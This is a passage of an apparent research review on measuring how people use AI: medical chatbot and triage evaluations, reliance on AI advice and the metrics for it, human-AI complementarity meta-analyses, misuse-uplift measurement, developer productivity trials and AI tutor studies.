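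All three models had the medical knowledge to recognise the danger once the patient mentioned the skipped injection, but they often failed to ask for the fact that mattered. In a further test, a language model played the patient and gave clinical details only when asked. Diabetes came up before a planned hint in one of three conversations without the instruction to ask questions first, and in none of the three with it, so in this test the instruction was not enough to make the models ask the right one. This was a small demonstration with no real patients, and the team scored the transcripts itself. It shows that the failure can happen but does not estimate how often.

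*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied people with real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, the Google team offered a symptom checker in the Fitbit app and randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five versions, all using Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user steer the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four drew out more information, in most cases by interviewing the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

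On average, these four versions were about 28% more accurate than the user-led one, counting a result as accurate if the right diagnosis was among the model's first five suggestions. It made no clear difference whether the model followed the standard questions that doctors learn or chose its own. Because the assignment was random, the style of conversation probably caused the improvement. The accuracy figures cover only people who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, fewer than one in ten of the participants, and Breda and colleagues could not check those diagnoses. Even so, the result supports Hua and colleagues' main point. A test that supplies all the facts at the start leaves the model nothing to ask, so it would have missed the difference between these versions.

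### Could a better test do without people?

Unrealistic tests may explain the difference, and a more natural test might make human participants unnecessary. ChatBench gives this idea some support, since letting the model answer freely cut the average error from 21 points to 10. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, explored a similar possibility for triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care.

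Fraile Navarro and colleagues started from a published finding that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. In that test, the model had to choose a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now) and was not allowed to ask questions. Their study varied the format but also had no human users. Language models wrote the patients' messages, and doctors checked them.

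In their first experiment, five models together chose the right level of urgency in 63.6% of trials in the exam format and 70.1% when the messages sounded like a patient's and the models could reply in their own words. In one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in none of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. An early version of the paper concluded that natural interaction "rescues" triage.

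The experiment had changed several things at once, however, and used newly written cases. For a second one, Fraile Navarro and colleagues took 60 case descriptions from the original study, gave them to six models, and varied the wording and the form of the answer separately. This time the natural format did worst:

| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 80.6% |
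| Like a patient's message | 84.4% | 78.7% |

They withdrew the claim about rescue. The score in the bottom right corner is low partly because free answers were often conditional. When the models were given symptoms of ketoacidosis but no blood readings, they typically advised the patient to check glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. Two automatic judges then had to reduce this plan to one letter, and they often chose C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. On the four clearest emergencies, the share of answers scored as not urgent enough rose from 17% in the original format to 50% in the natural one. The models wrote new answers for each format, so the experiment can't fully separate worse advice from harsher scoring.

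The effect of format also depends on the model. *AcuityBench* (2026) compares exam questions and conversations on 527 cases with a clear correct level of urgency. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.3% on the exam questions and 72.7% in conversation, while GPT-5.4 scored 77.2% on both. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 63.0% on the exam questions to 70.0% in conversation. The format therefore changed whether Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4 scored higher.

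A better static test is worth writing because it can remove errors that the test itself creates, such as those caused by not letting the model write out a calculation. But its writer still has to decide in advance what the user will say, and the conversations in ChatBench often went wrong in what the user said.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a multi-turn test in which the model can ask questions and get prewritten patient answers before anyone scores its advice. Such a test could credit a model for asking about diabetes, but it would not measure whether a real patient reads the whole message, knows the answer and replies.

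## How people decide whether to follow an AI's answer

A correct reply helps only if the user accepts it. Some ChatBench participants submitted a wrong answer even though the chatbot had given them the right one. People also make the opposite mistake, dropping a right answer because the AI suggests a wrong one. Following the AI when it is wrong is called overreliance, and rejecting it when it is right is called underreliance. To measure either, researchers have to separate the AI's influence from what the person would have answered anyway.

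### Answer, advice, answer

In the standard experiment, a person answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. The design comes from psychological research on how people take advice from each other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI, 20 of which used this design.

When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*:

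weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose someone guesses that a flat will rent for £1,000 a month, an AI estimates £1,400, and the person settles on £1,100. The weight of advice is (1,100 − 1,000) / (1,400 − 1,000) = 0.25, so the person moved a quarter of the way to the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means that they ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first guess. Averages can mislead, because an average of 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway or that half the people adopted the advice and the other half ignored it. The weight also doesn't show whether the person was right to move, since the best weight would be 0 if the flat actually rents for £1,000.

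Yes-or-no decisions leave no room to move halfway. For these, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates:

- The *switching rate* covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person changes to the right answer. (Their name for it is "relative AI reliance".)
- The *holding rate* covers cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps the right answer ("relative self-reliance").

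Both rates exclude cases where the AI agrees with the person's first answer, because if the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

An older method counts how often people end up following correct and incorrect advice, without recording their answers before they see it. Ten of the 22 studies in the review used this method, and ten used the two rates. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether a doctor who followed incorrect advice abandoned a correct diagnosis or would have missed the disease anyway.

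Asking people for a first answer may itself reduce overreliance because, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge, those who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Most people don't write down their own answer before they open a chatbot, so they may follow its advice more readily than these experiments suggest.

### One hundred cases

Suppose a person and an AI each judge 100 cases. The person alone is right in 70 and the AI alone in 80. The table shows how many cases the person gets right after seeing the AI's advice if both rates are 60%, and if both are 80%. It assumes that the person doesn't change their answer when the AI agrees with them, and never finds the right answer when they and the AI both start out wrong.

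| Who is right at first | Cases | Right after advice, rates of 60% | Right after advice, rates of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Only the person | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 84 |

If the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice 60% of the time, and switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one equally often, the advice raises their score from 70 to 78. They would have scored 80 by accepting every answer unread. According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person beats the AI when they save more right answers by rejecting its wrong advice than they miss by rejecting its right advice. Here the person saves 6 and misses 8. If both rates rise to 80%, they save 8 and miss only 4. Their score of 84 is then higher than either the person or the AI achieves alone, which is called complementarity.

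A person can fall short because they follow the AI too rarely or because they can't tell its good advice from its bad. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a way to calculate the two losses separately. In the example with rates of 60%, the person follows the AI in 16 of the 30 cases where only one of them is right (12 rightly and 4 wrongly). If they had picked those 16 at random, they would have averaged about 75 right answers overall, so their judgement adds about three right answers. Following the AI more often would bring them up to about 80. To do much better than that, they would need to get better at judging which advice to accept, and most of the experiments below try to improve that judgement.

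### Explanations

Having the AI give its reasons might help people spot the bad ones. Schemmer and colleagues tested this by asking 200 online participants to classify 16 hotel reviews each as genuine or fake. Participants then saw the AI's verdict on each review and could change their answer. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI most. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, to get enough cases of bad advice.

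The highlighting raised the switching rate from 30% to 39%, which was only just statistically significant. The holding rate went from 72% to 69%, which could be chance. The explanations therefore reduced underreliance but didn't help people resist wrong advice. Unaided participants got about 55% right on this task, barely better than guessing, so they knew little that would help them check the AI's reasons.

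Other kinds of explanation raise one rate but lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher switching rate than those that listed important features, but a lower holding rate than no explanation. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an image-classification experiment with 126 people, found the reverse for explanations shown with confidence scores, with people holding firm more often and switching less. A change in one rate alone can't show whether an explanation improved anyone's judgement, because people who simply become more willing to follow the AI will switch more and hold firm less.

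In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased the share of decisions in which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no clear difference in how often people overrode the AI when it was wrong: 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

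Whether explanations help probably depends on how easy they make it to check the answer. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. For example, checking a completed sudoku is much faster than solving it. But when an AI judges whether a hotel review is fake and highlights the word "luxury", the reader still has to work out whether the review is fake. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) likewise reports that explanations listing important features rarely help people rely on AI appropriately.

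Raees and Papangelis note that people are less likely to overrely on AI when a mistake would have consequences for them, such as sending their boss an unprofessional email, than when they are labelling the mood of a tweet. Most participants in these experiments are paid online workers with little to lose, so they may check the AI's answers less than people who are affected by the result.

### Confidence that tracks correctness

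People respond strongly to how sure an AI sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when only its opening words changed. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". Even "I'm fairly sure it's", which means nearly the same as "I'm pretty sure it's", raised the rate to 68%. This is useful if the AI sounds sure mainly when it is right, but an AI that always sounds sure can lead people to rely on wrong answers.

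In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) gave people AIs that were equally accurate but differed in how well their confidence tracked their correctness, to test how much that difference matters. They measured it with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the confidence scores are no better than a coin toss for telling right answers from wrong, and an AUC of 1 means they separate the two perfectly.

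This property, *metacognitive sensitivity*, differs from calibration, which is how closely confidence scores match the actual success rate. An AI that is right 66% of the time and always reports 66% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the user choose which answers to accept. An AI that reports 95% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong is badly overconfident, but a user who learns the pattern can catch every error.

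The 110 participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and said which of four colours was the most common. They rated their confidence, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own. The program showed the correct answer after each of the 100 trials, so people could learn how much to trust the AI. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five simulated AIs.

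| AI's accuracy | AUC | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

When the AI's confidence scores were uninformative, people were about as accurate as the AI. As the scores became more informative, people's final answers became more accurate, even though the AI's own accuracy did not increase. People who used the AI in the last row, which was right only 55% of the time, were as accurate as the best of the other groups.

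A calculation shows how that can happen. If people followed the 55% AI whenever it was right and answered for themselves whenever it was wrong, they would score 55% plus 57% of the remaining 45%, or about 81%. This assumes that they find the questions the AI gets wrong no harder than the rest. The same calculation for the 66% AI with an AUC of 0.99 gives 84%. The second AI is 11 points more accurate, but a perfect user would score only about 3 points higher with it, because the user can correct errors that the AI signals. A user who knows nothing about the task can't correct them, so the more accurate AI is always the better choice for that user.

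Each AI had only 21 to 23 users, and the dot task is very different from medical or legal questions. Chatbot users also rarely learn immediately whether an answer was right. But the experiment identifies something that an accuracy score leaves out. Li and Steyvers also examined 102 versions of older open language models on a reading test. Accuracy and sensitivity were strongly but not perfectly correlated (0.84), so ranking models by accuracy won't always put the most sensitive ones first.

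*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested how people use advice from an AI whose stated confidence is sometimes misleading. In the experiment, 272 people judged from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right 80% of the time, and most groups saw its advice alongside the details, without answering first. People with no AI scored 78.0%, those who saw only its predictions scored 79.0%, and those who also saw its confidence scored 82.5%. People told in advance that the AI was 80% accurate scored 79.6%, not significantly better than those with no AI.

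The researchers chose the AI's mistakes so that its confidence was suitably low in half of them and too high in the other half. Showing people confidence scores improved the average result compared with showing only the predictions. The scores made people less likely to follow the low-confidence mistakes but more likely to follow the overconfident ones.

### Forced pauses

Another approach uses a *cognitive forcing function*, which interrupts people so that they think before accepting an answer, as a checklist does in an operating theatre. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions, in which people had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, click a button to see it, or answer first. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer. A simulated AI identified the right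 ingredient 75% of the time. The comparison groups saw its advice and an explanation immediately, and some also saw a note when the AI was unsure.

The three pauses worked about equally well, so the researchers pooled them. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
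| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the pauses more than tripled the share of correct choices, but people still chose correctly much less often than those who worked without AI.

The pauses raised overall accuracy by only 1 point, which suggests that they also made some decisions worse. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the cases, so a 19-point improvement in those cases should have raised the total by nearly 5 points. This implies that accuracy in the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%, presumably because the pauses led some people to reject good advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes the same trade-off in other research on forcing functions. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate also lowered overreliance and raised underreliance, whether or not the AI was accurate.

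Pauses don't help everyone equally. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by how much they said they enjoyed thinking hard. Among those who enjoyed it more, the rate of following wrong advice fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Forcing functions also failed in a psychiatry study cited by *AI Watchdog*, in which 373 people judged patients' risk of violence and none of three designs reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations.

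### Checking plans and drafts

Most of this research concerns single decisions, such as whether a review is fake, but current chatbots and agents produce long documents, often after presenting a plan for the user to approve. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five office tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. Before deciding whether a draft was ready, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if one step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

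People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, and those who considered "what if" questions accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The paper's summary describes the assumptions exercise as the most effective at reducing overreliance, which overstates the results. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between tasks and people, the exercise was associated with less accurate feedback than no exercise. The evidence that forced thinking helps people catch errors in an AI's plans is therefore weak so far.

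Long tasks also make reliance harder to detect from the final result. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study presented at that year's CHI conference on human-computer interaction. The study found signs of overreliance in people's behaviour during a conversation that were not visible in their final results. For example, someone might paste in a whole draft without reading it, and the draft might happen to contain no mistakes. Reliance can grow with use, but few experiments follow the same people for long enough to see whether such habits form.

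### Why asking about trust is not enough

What people report about their trust in an AI is only loosely related to what they do, which limits the use of questionnaires as a much cheaper alternative to these experiments. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so differences in stated reliance account for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour (0.425 squared). People can also follow an adviser they don't trust. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank's adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option available.

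A questionnaire could predict people's behaviour perfectly and still not show whether that behaviour was sensible. In the hotel-review experiment, people who trusted the AI more had a higher switching rate and a lower holding rate, so trust helped them when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The explanations raised the switching rate without changing reported trust, which averaged about 4.4 out of 7 in both groups.

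High user ratings can be a sign of worse decisions. In the meal experiment, participants who trusted the AI more did worse on the cases it got wrong. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, people rated the "what if" questions as more helpful than the search for assumptions, although they accepted more faulty drafts after answering them.

### When there is no right answer

Even when a right answer exists, researchers disagree about what counts as appropriate reliance. If a machine is right 99% of the time and its user 50% of the time, one older definition that Schemmer and colleagues discuss says the user should always follow the machine, because that gives the best results. But a case-by-case count would record overreliance each time the machine erred, even if the user couldn't have noticed the error. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same task,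 so people aren't penalized for following advice that looked sound but turned out to be wrong.

A more serious objection is that many questions people bring to chatbots have no agreed answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have developed these measures mainly for classification tasks, but generative AI output often has no fixed standard of correctness. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) raises the same problem for personal and moral advice. If a woman is inclined to care for her father at home and changes her mind after a chatbot recommends a nursing home, no answer key can show whether she was right to switch.

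Weight of advice still works in such cases because it doesn't require a right answer. She could rate how strongly she favours the nursing home from 0 to 100, before and after the chat. The result would show how much the chatbot had influenced her, but not whether that influence was justified.

Researchers can still test whether people catch mistakes in the parts of the decision that can be checked, such as the nursing home's fees. They can also test whether the chatbot gives the same advice when the facts are the same. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that AI advice influences people's moral judgements even when it is inconsistent. If the chatbot recommended the nursing home to one group of people and home care to another on identical facts, and both groups followed it, the merits of the case could not explain all of its influence.

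The same paper notes that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. The switching and holding rates don't measure this because they exclude cases where the AI agrees with the person's first answer. A man who already wanted the nursing home might become certain of it because of a bad argument, and neither rate would change.

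## Whether people do better with AI, in experiments and at work

People who follow good advice and reject bad advice should get better results, but how much better depends on what they are compared with. *Augmentation* means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. *Complementarity* is a stricter standard, because the person with AI also has to beat the AI alone. Suppose a solicitor finds 60 of 100 faulty clauses in a set of contracts, a program finds 85, and the solicitor using the program finds 75. This is augmentation, because the solicitor finds 15 more clauses with the program, but it isn't complementarity, because together they find 10 fewer than the program finds alone. A firm whose solicitors must sign off every contract has a reason to buy the program, but one that only wants the faults found would do better to run it without the solicitor.

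### What a hundred experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made both comparisons in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. They found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, with 370 results in total. They converted each result into Hedges' g, a standardized effect size corrected for small samples, to put accuracy, error rates and quality ratings on one scale.

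On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23 standard deviations. Using only the stronger of the two would therefore usually have given better results than combining them.

The shortfall came from experiments in which the AI was stronger. When people alone beat the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI alone was stronger, the combination fell 0.54 short of it, even though these people gained a lot from the AI's help (0.74 compared with working alone). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from one earlier study, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI:

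| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at noticing its mistakes. Someone who knows birds can see that the AI has named the wrong one, while someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews has little basis for judging the AI's answer. If the person's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right about 88% of the hotel reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27), which left room for improvement, but when the two disagreed, people chose the wrong answer too often to benefit.

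The type of task mattered too. Combinations fell short by 0.27 when people chose between fixed options, but came out 0.19 ahead when they created something, such as a text or an image. The 0.19 gain comes from only 34 results and could be chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Creative work often includes routine parts that a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments in the collection divided the work between them in advance.

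These averages poorly predict how any particular use will turn out, because the results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. Most of the experiments also predate today's language models and often used simple classifiers, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*.

### The same pattern with generative AI

A newer meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, and has similar results. AI agents searched for experiments, read them and extracted the numbers, and they will keep adding new experiments. The October 2026 version has 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better, people alone or AI alone.

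The second figure rests on 171 results, about 9% of the total, because few experiments with generative AI also tested the AI by itself, even though that is usually the cheapest part of such a study. The other 91% can't show whether the person improved on what the model would have done alone. The collection also lags behind the technology because it includes only peer-reviewed papers. Researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents' errors could be more common than those checks suggest.

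Human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which fits the earlier suggestion about dividing the work. People also gained more when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no clear effect of explanations. Both findings come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the experiments may be responsible.

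People may also do badly with AI in experiments because they get little chance to learn when to trust it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials with no practice. Only 10 of the papers had conditions in which participants found out whether each answer was right.

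When the AI gave explanations and participants got this feedback, people and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone, by 0.30. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short of it by 0.31. The uncertainty range for the first estimate includes zero, and none of the papers varied only the feedback. Still, the result fits Li and Steyvers's dot experiment, in which people saw the correct answer after every trial and learned to use the AI's confidence well. Berger and colleagues conclude that the usual experiments underestimate what people and AI can do together. Whether that applies at work depends on how much feedback the job provides. A weather forecaster learns by the next day whether the AI was right, but a manager who rejects a job applicant on its advice may never find out.

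### Ability alone and ability with AI

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) examines whether the people who do best alone also do best with AI. Group averages can't show this, and raw individual scores are not much better, since one person may have had easier questions than another. The paper therefore uses item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who answered different questions. It applies the method to answers from 667 people in ChatBench, the study in which people answered some questions alone and others with GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

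Their model gives each person *i* two abilities, θ for working alone and κ for working with AI. Each question *j* has a difficulty β for people alone and an adjustment γ for how that difficulty changes when they have the AI:

probability of a right answer alone = L(θᵢ − βⱼ)

probability of a right answer with AI = L(κᵢ − (βⱼ + γⱼ))

L is the logistic function, L(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. Here x is ability minus difficulty, so the probability is 50% when the two are equal. Take a woman whose ability is θ = 0 alone and κ = 1.5 with AI, and a hard question with difficulty β = 1 that becomes slightly easier with AI (γ = −0.2). Her chance of answering correctly is L(−1), or 27%, alone and L(0.7), or 67%, with AI. Her personal boost is κ − θ = 1.5. Most people answered only three questions alone, so the model moves extreme estimates towards the group average,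 and Riedl and Weidmann make claims about the group rather than any one person's rank.

Llama raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points and GPT-4o by 24. People who were weaker alone gained more, partly because strong ones had less room to improve on a multiple-choice test. The correlation between people's ability alone and their ability with AI was only 0.34, so the best people alone were not always the best with AI. The correlation was 0.64 among those who had answered six questions alone, which gives a more reliable measure. The two abilities are therefore probably distinct, but they overlap more than the 0.34 correlation suggests.

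To find out what the second ability consists of, Riedl and Weidmann had a language model rate people's messages for signs that the writer was thinking about what the chatbot knew and needed to be told. Higher ratings were linked to better results with AI, but not clearly to results without it. But the rating scheme also gives credit for greetings, thanks and requests for explanation, so it may partly reflect thorough or polite writing. Riedl and Weidmann accept that they have not shown that thinking about the chatbot's knowledge causes better results.

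### Gains where the AI alone fails

Riedl and Weidmann found that people did better with a chatbot even on questions it couldn't answer by itself, which suggests they did more than copy its answers. They gained less on these questions than on ones it could answer. Someone with a 40% chance of answering correctly alone would rise to about 60% with the AI's help on a question it couldn't solve by itself, and to about 73% on one it could.

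This finding depends heavily on how the study defines AI failure. Riedl and Weidmann counted a question as unsolvable if the model, limited to a single-letter reply, got it right in no more than half its attempts. In the chat, the same model could write out its working, as in ChatBench's free-text test, so it could answer many of the "unsolvable" questions. Some of the people who improved on those questions may just have copied a correct answer from the model.

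The same problem affects a comparison that Riedl and Weidmann use as a check. In an older experiment with 1,621 people, where the AI gave fixed advice and nobody could talk to it, people with AI did worse than people alone on all 23 questions the AI got wrong. Riedl and Weidmann take the contrast as a sign that conversation adds something one-way advice does not. But "wrong" refers to the advice people saw in the older experiment, and to a separate test of the model in ChatBench.

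Another analysis in the same paper avoids this weakness by using the model's free-text accuracy. On questions that both the person and the model would probably have got wrong alone, people with AI scored 4.6 points higher than the more accurate of the two would have. The plausible range is 0.9 to 8.1 points, so this is better evidence that conversation produces a real, though modest, gain.

### Why two papers disagree about GPT-4o

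Riedl and Weidmann report that people using GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone. Chang and colleagues, who collected the data, report that these people fell short of it in maths. Both statements are correct, because the two papers use different scores for the model alone. Averaging Chang and colleagues' results over all 396 questions gives these figures:

| Model | People alone | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | People with model |
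|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 71% | 87% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 61% | 39% | 64% | 69% |

Riedl and Weidmann use 71% as the score for GPT-4o alone, which it got when answering with only a letter. People using the model scored 7 points higher than that, but 9 points lower than the model alone when it answered in free text. Free text is the fairer baseline, because someone deciding whether to hand a question to GPT-4o would let it write out its reasoning. By that standard, the study found augmentation, since people did better with GPT-4o than without it, but not complementarity, since they did worse than GPT-4o alone.

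People using Llama do beat both baselines, scoring 69% against 64% for Llama alone and 61% for people alone. But assigning each subject to whichever does better on it alone would work about as well. If people answered the moral questions, 79% of which they got right alone, and Llama answered everything else, the combined score would be about 70%.

### Uplift and the risk of misuse

Safety researchers use the term *uplift* for how much a model increases what a person can do beyond what their existing tools allow. Applied to misuse, it means the extra ability to cause harm. A model that states dangerous facts may provide little uplift if anyone can find those facts with a search engine. Uplift might instead come from a model that helps a beginner through a task they couldn't otherwise complete, even if no single reply looks alarming.

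*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring uplift as a ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. It recommends testing three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to carry out an attack, researchers use harmless tasks that require similar skills. They have to show that results on these tasks predict results on similar tasks, which is difficult when they can't test the dangerous task itself.

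If volunteers complete 10% of a safe task with web search and 25% with the model, the uplift is 2.5. Such ratios are easy to compare but can mislead when few people succeed without the model. A rise from 1% to 5% is an uplift of 5. A rise from 50% to 90% is an uplift of only 1.8, though it adds ten times as many successes. If nobody succeeds without the model but some do with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro, Song and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked.

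They also want larger samples than are usual in behavioural research. If a study is too small, it may find no significant uplift even though the model is dangerous, and missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They therefore ask for at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying uplift.

The biology study by Zhang and colleagues shows how much uplift and complementarity can differ. Novices using the models had an uplift of roughly 3.4 over people with only the internet, but on LAB-Bench they reached only 70% of the score the models achieved alone. This shortfall is not reassuring about misuse, because a more skilled user might get closer to the model's own score.

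### Developers who felt faster

Most of these experiments used short tasks that researchers had chosen. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran one of the most careful trials using work that people would have done anyway, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The trial involved 16 programmers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average.

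The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, that took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Defining the tasks in advance matters because some earlier studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can raise those numbers by writing longer code or encouraging people to split up their work.

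Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Economists had forecast a 39% saving, and machine-learning experts 38%.

In an earlier trial at Google, by contrast, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 engineers one complex task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error (*How much does AI impact development speed?*). METR's developers knew their projects extremely well and had to meet high standards, so AI had less to add and they had more to check. Becker and colleagues say that their result doesn't apply to programming in general or to later models. A coding benchmark couldn't have revealed this result, because it ends when the model's code passes automatic tests, whereas these developers also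 had to explain the task to the AI, fix its code and get it past a reviewer.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. By February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part before. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates extend to a 9% slowdown (METR, 2026). METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the developers who valued AI most were the hardest to study. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others.

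Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR therefore calls its new data very weak evidence about the size of the change.

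Surveys avoid these problems because respondents don't have to give up AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When respondents were asked about the value of their work instead, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Some of this gap makes sense because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may add little to the project.

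The lower figures could still be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at published work from two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

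### Three trials of AI tutors

A tutor's answers matter only insofar as they help the student learn. Three randomized trials published in 2026 reached different results. In Sierra Leone, teachers led classes in using a tutor based on Google's Gemini for eight weeks. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than students there usually gain in a year. That would move an average student ahead of about 60% of a comparison group. Students who were already stronger gained the most. Google was testing its own product, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

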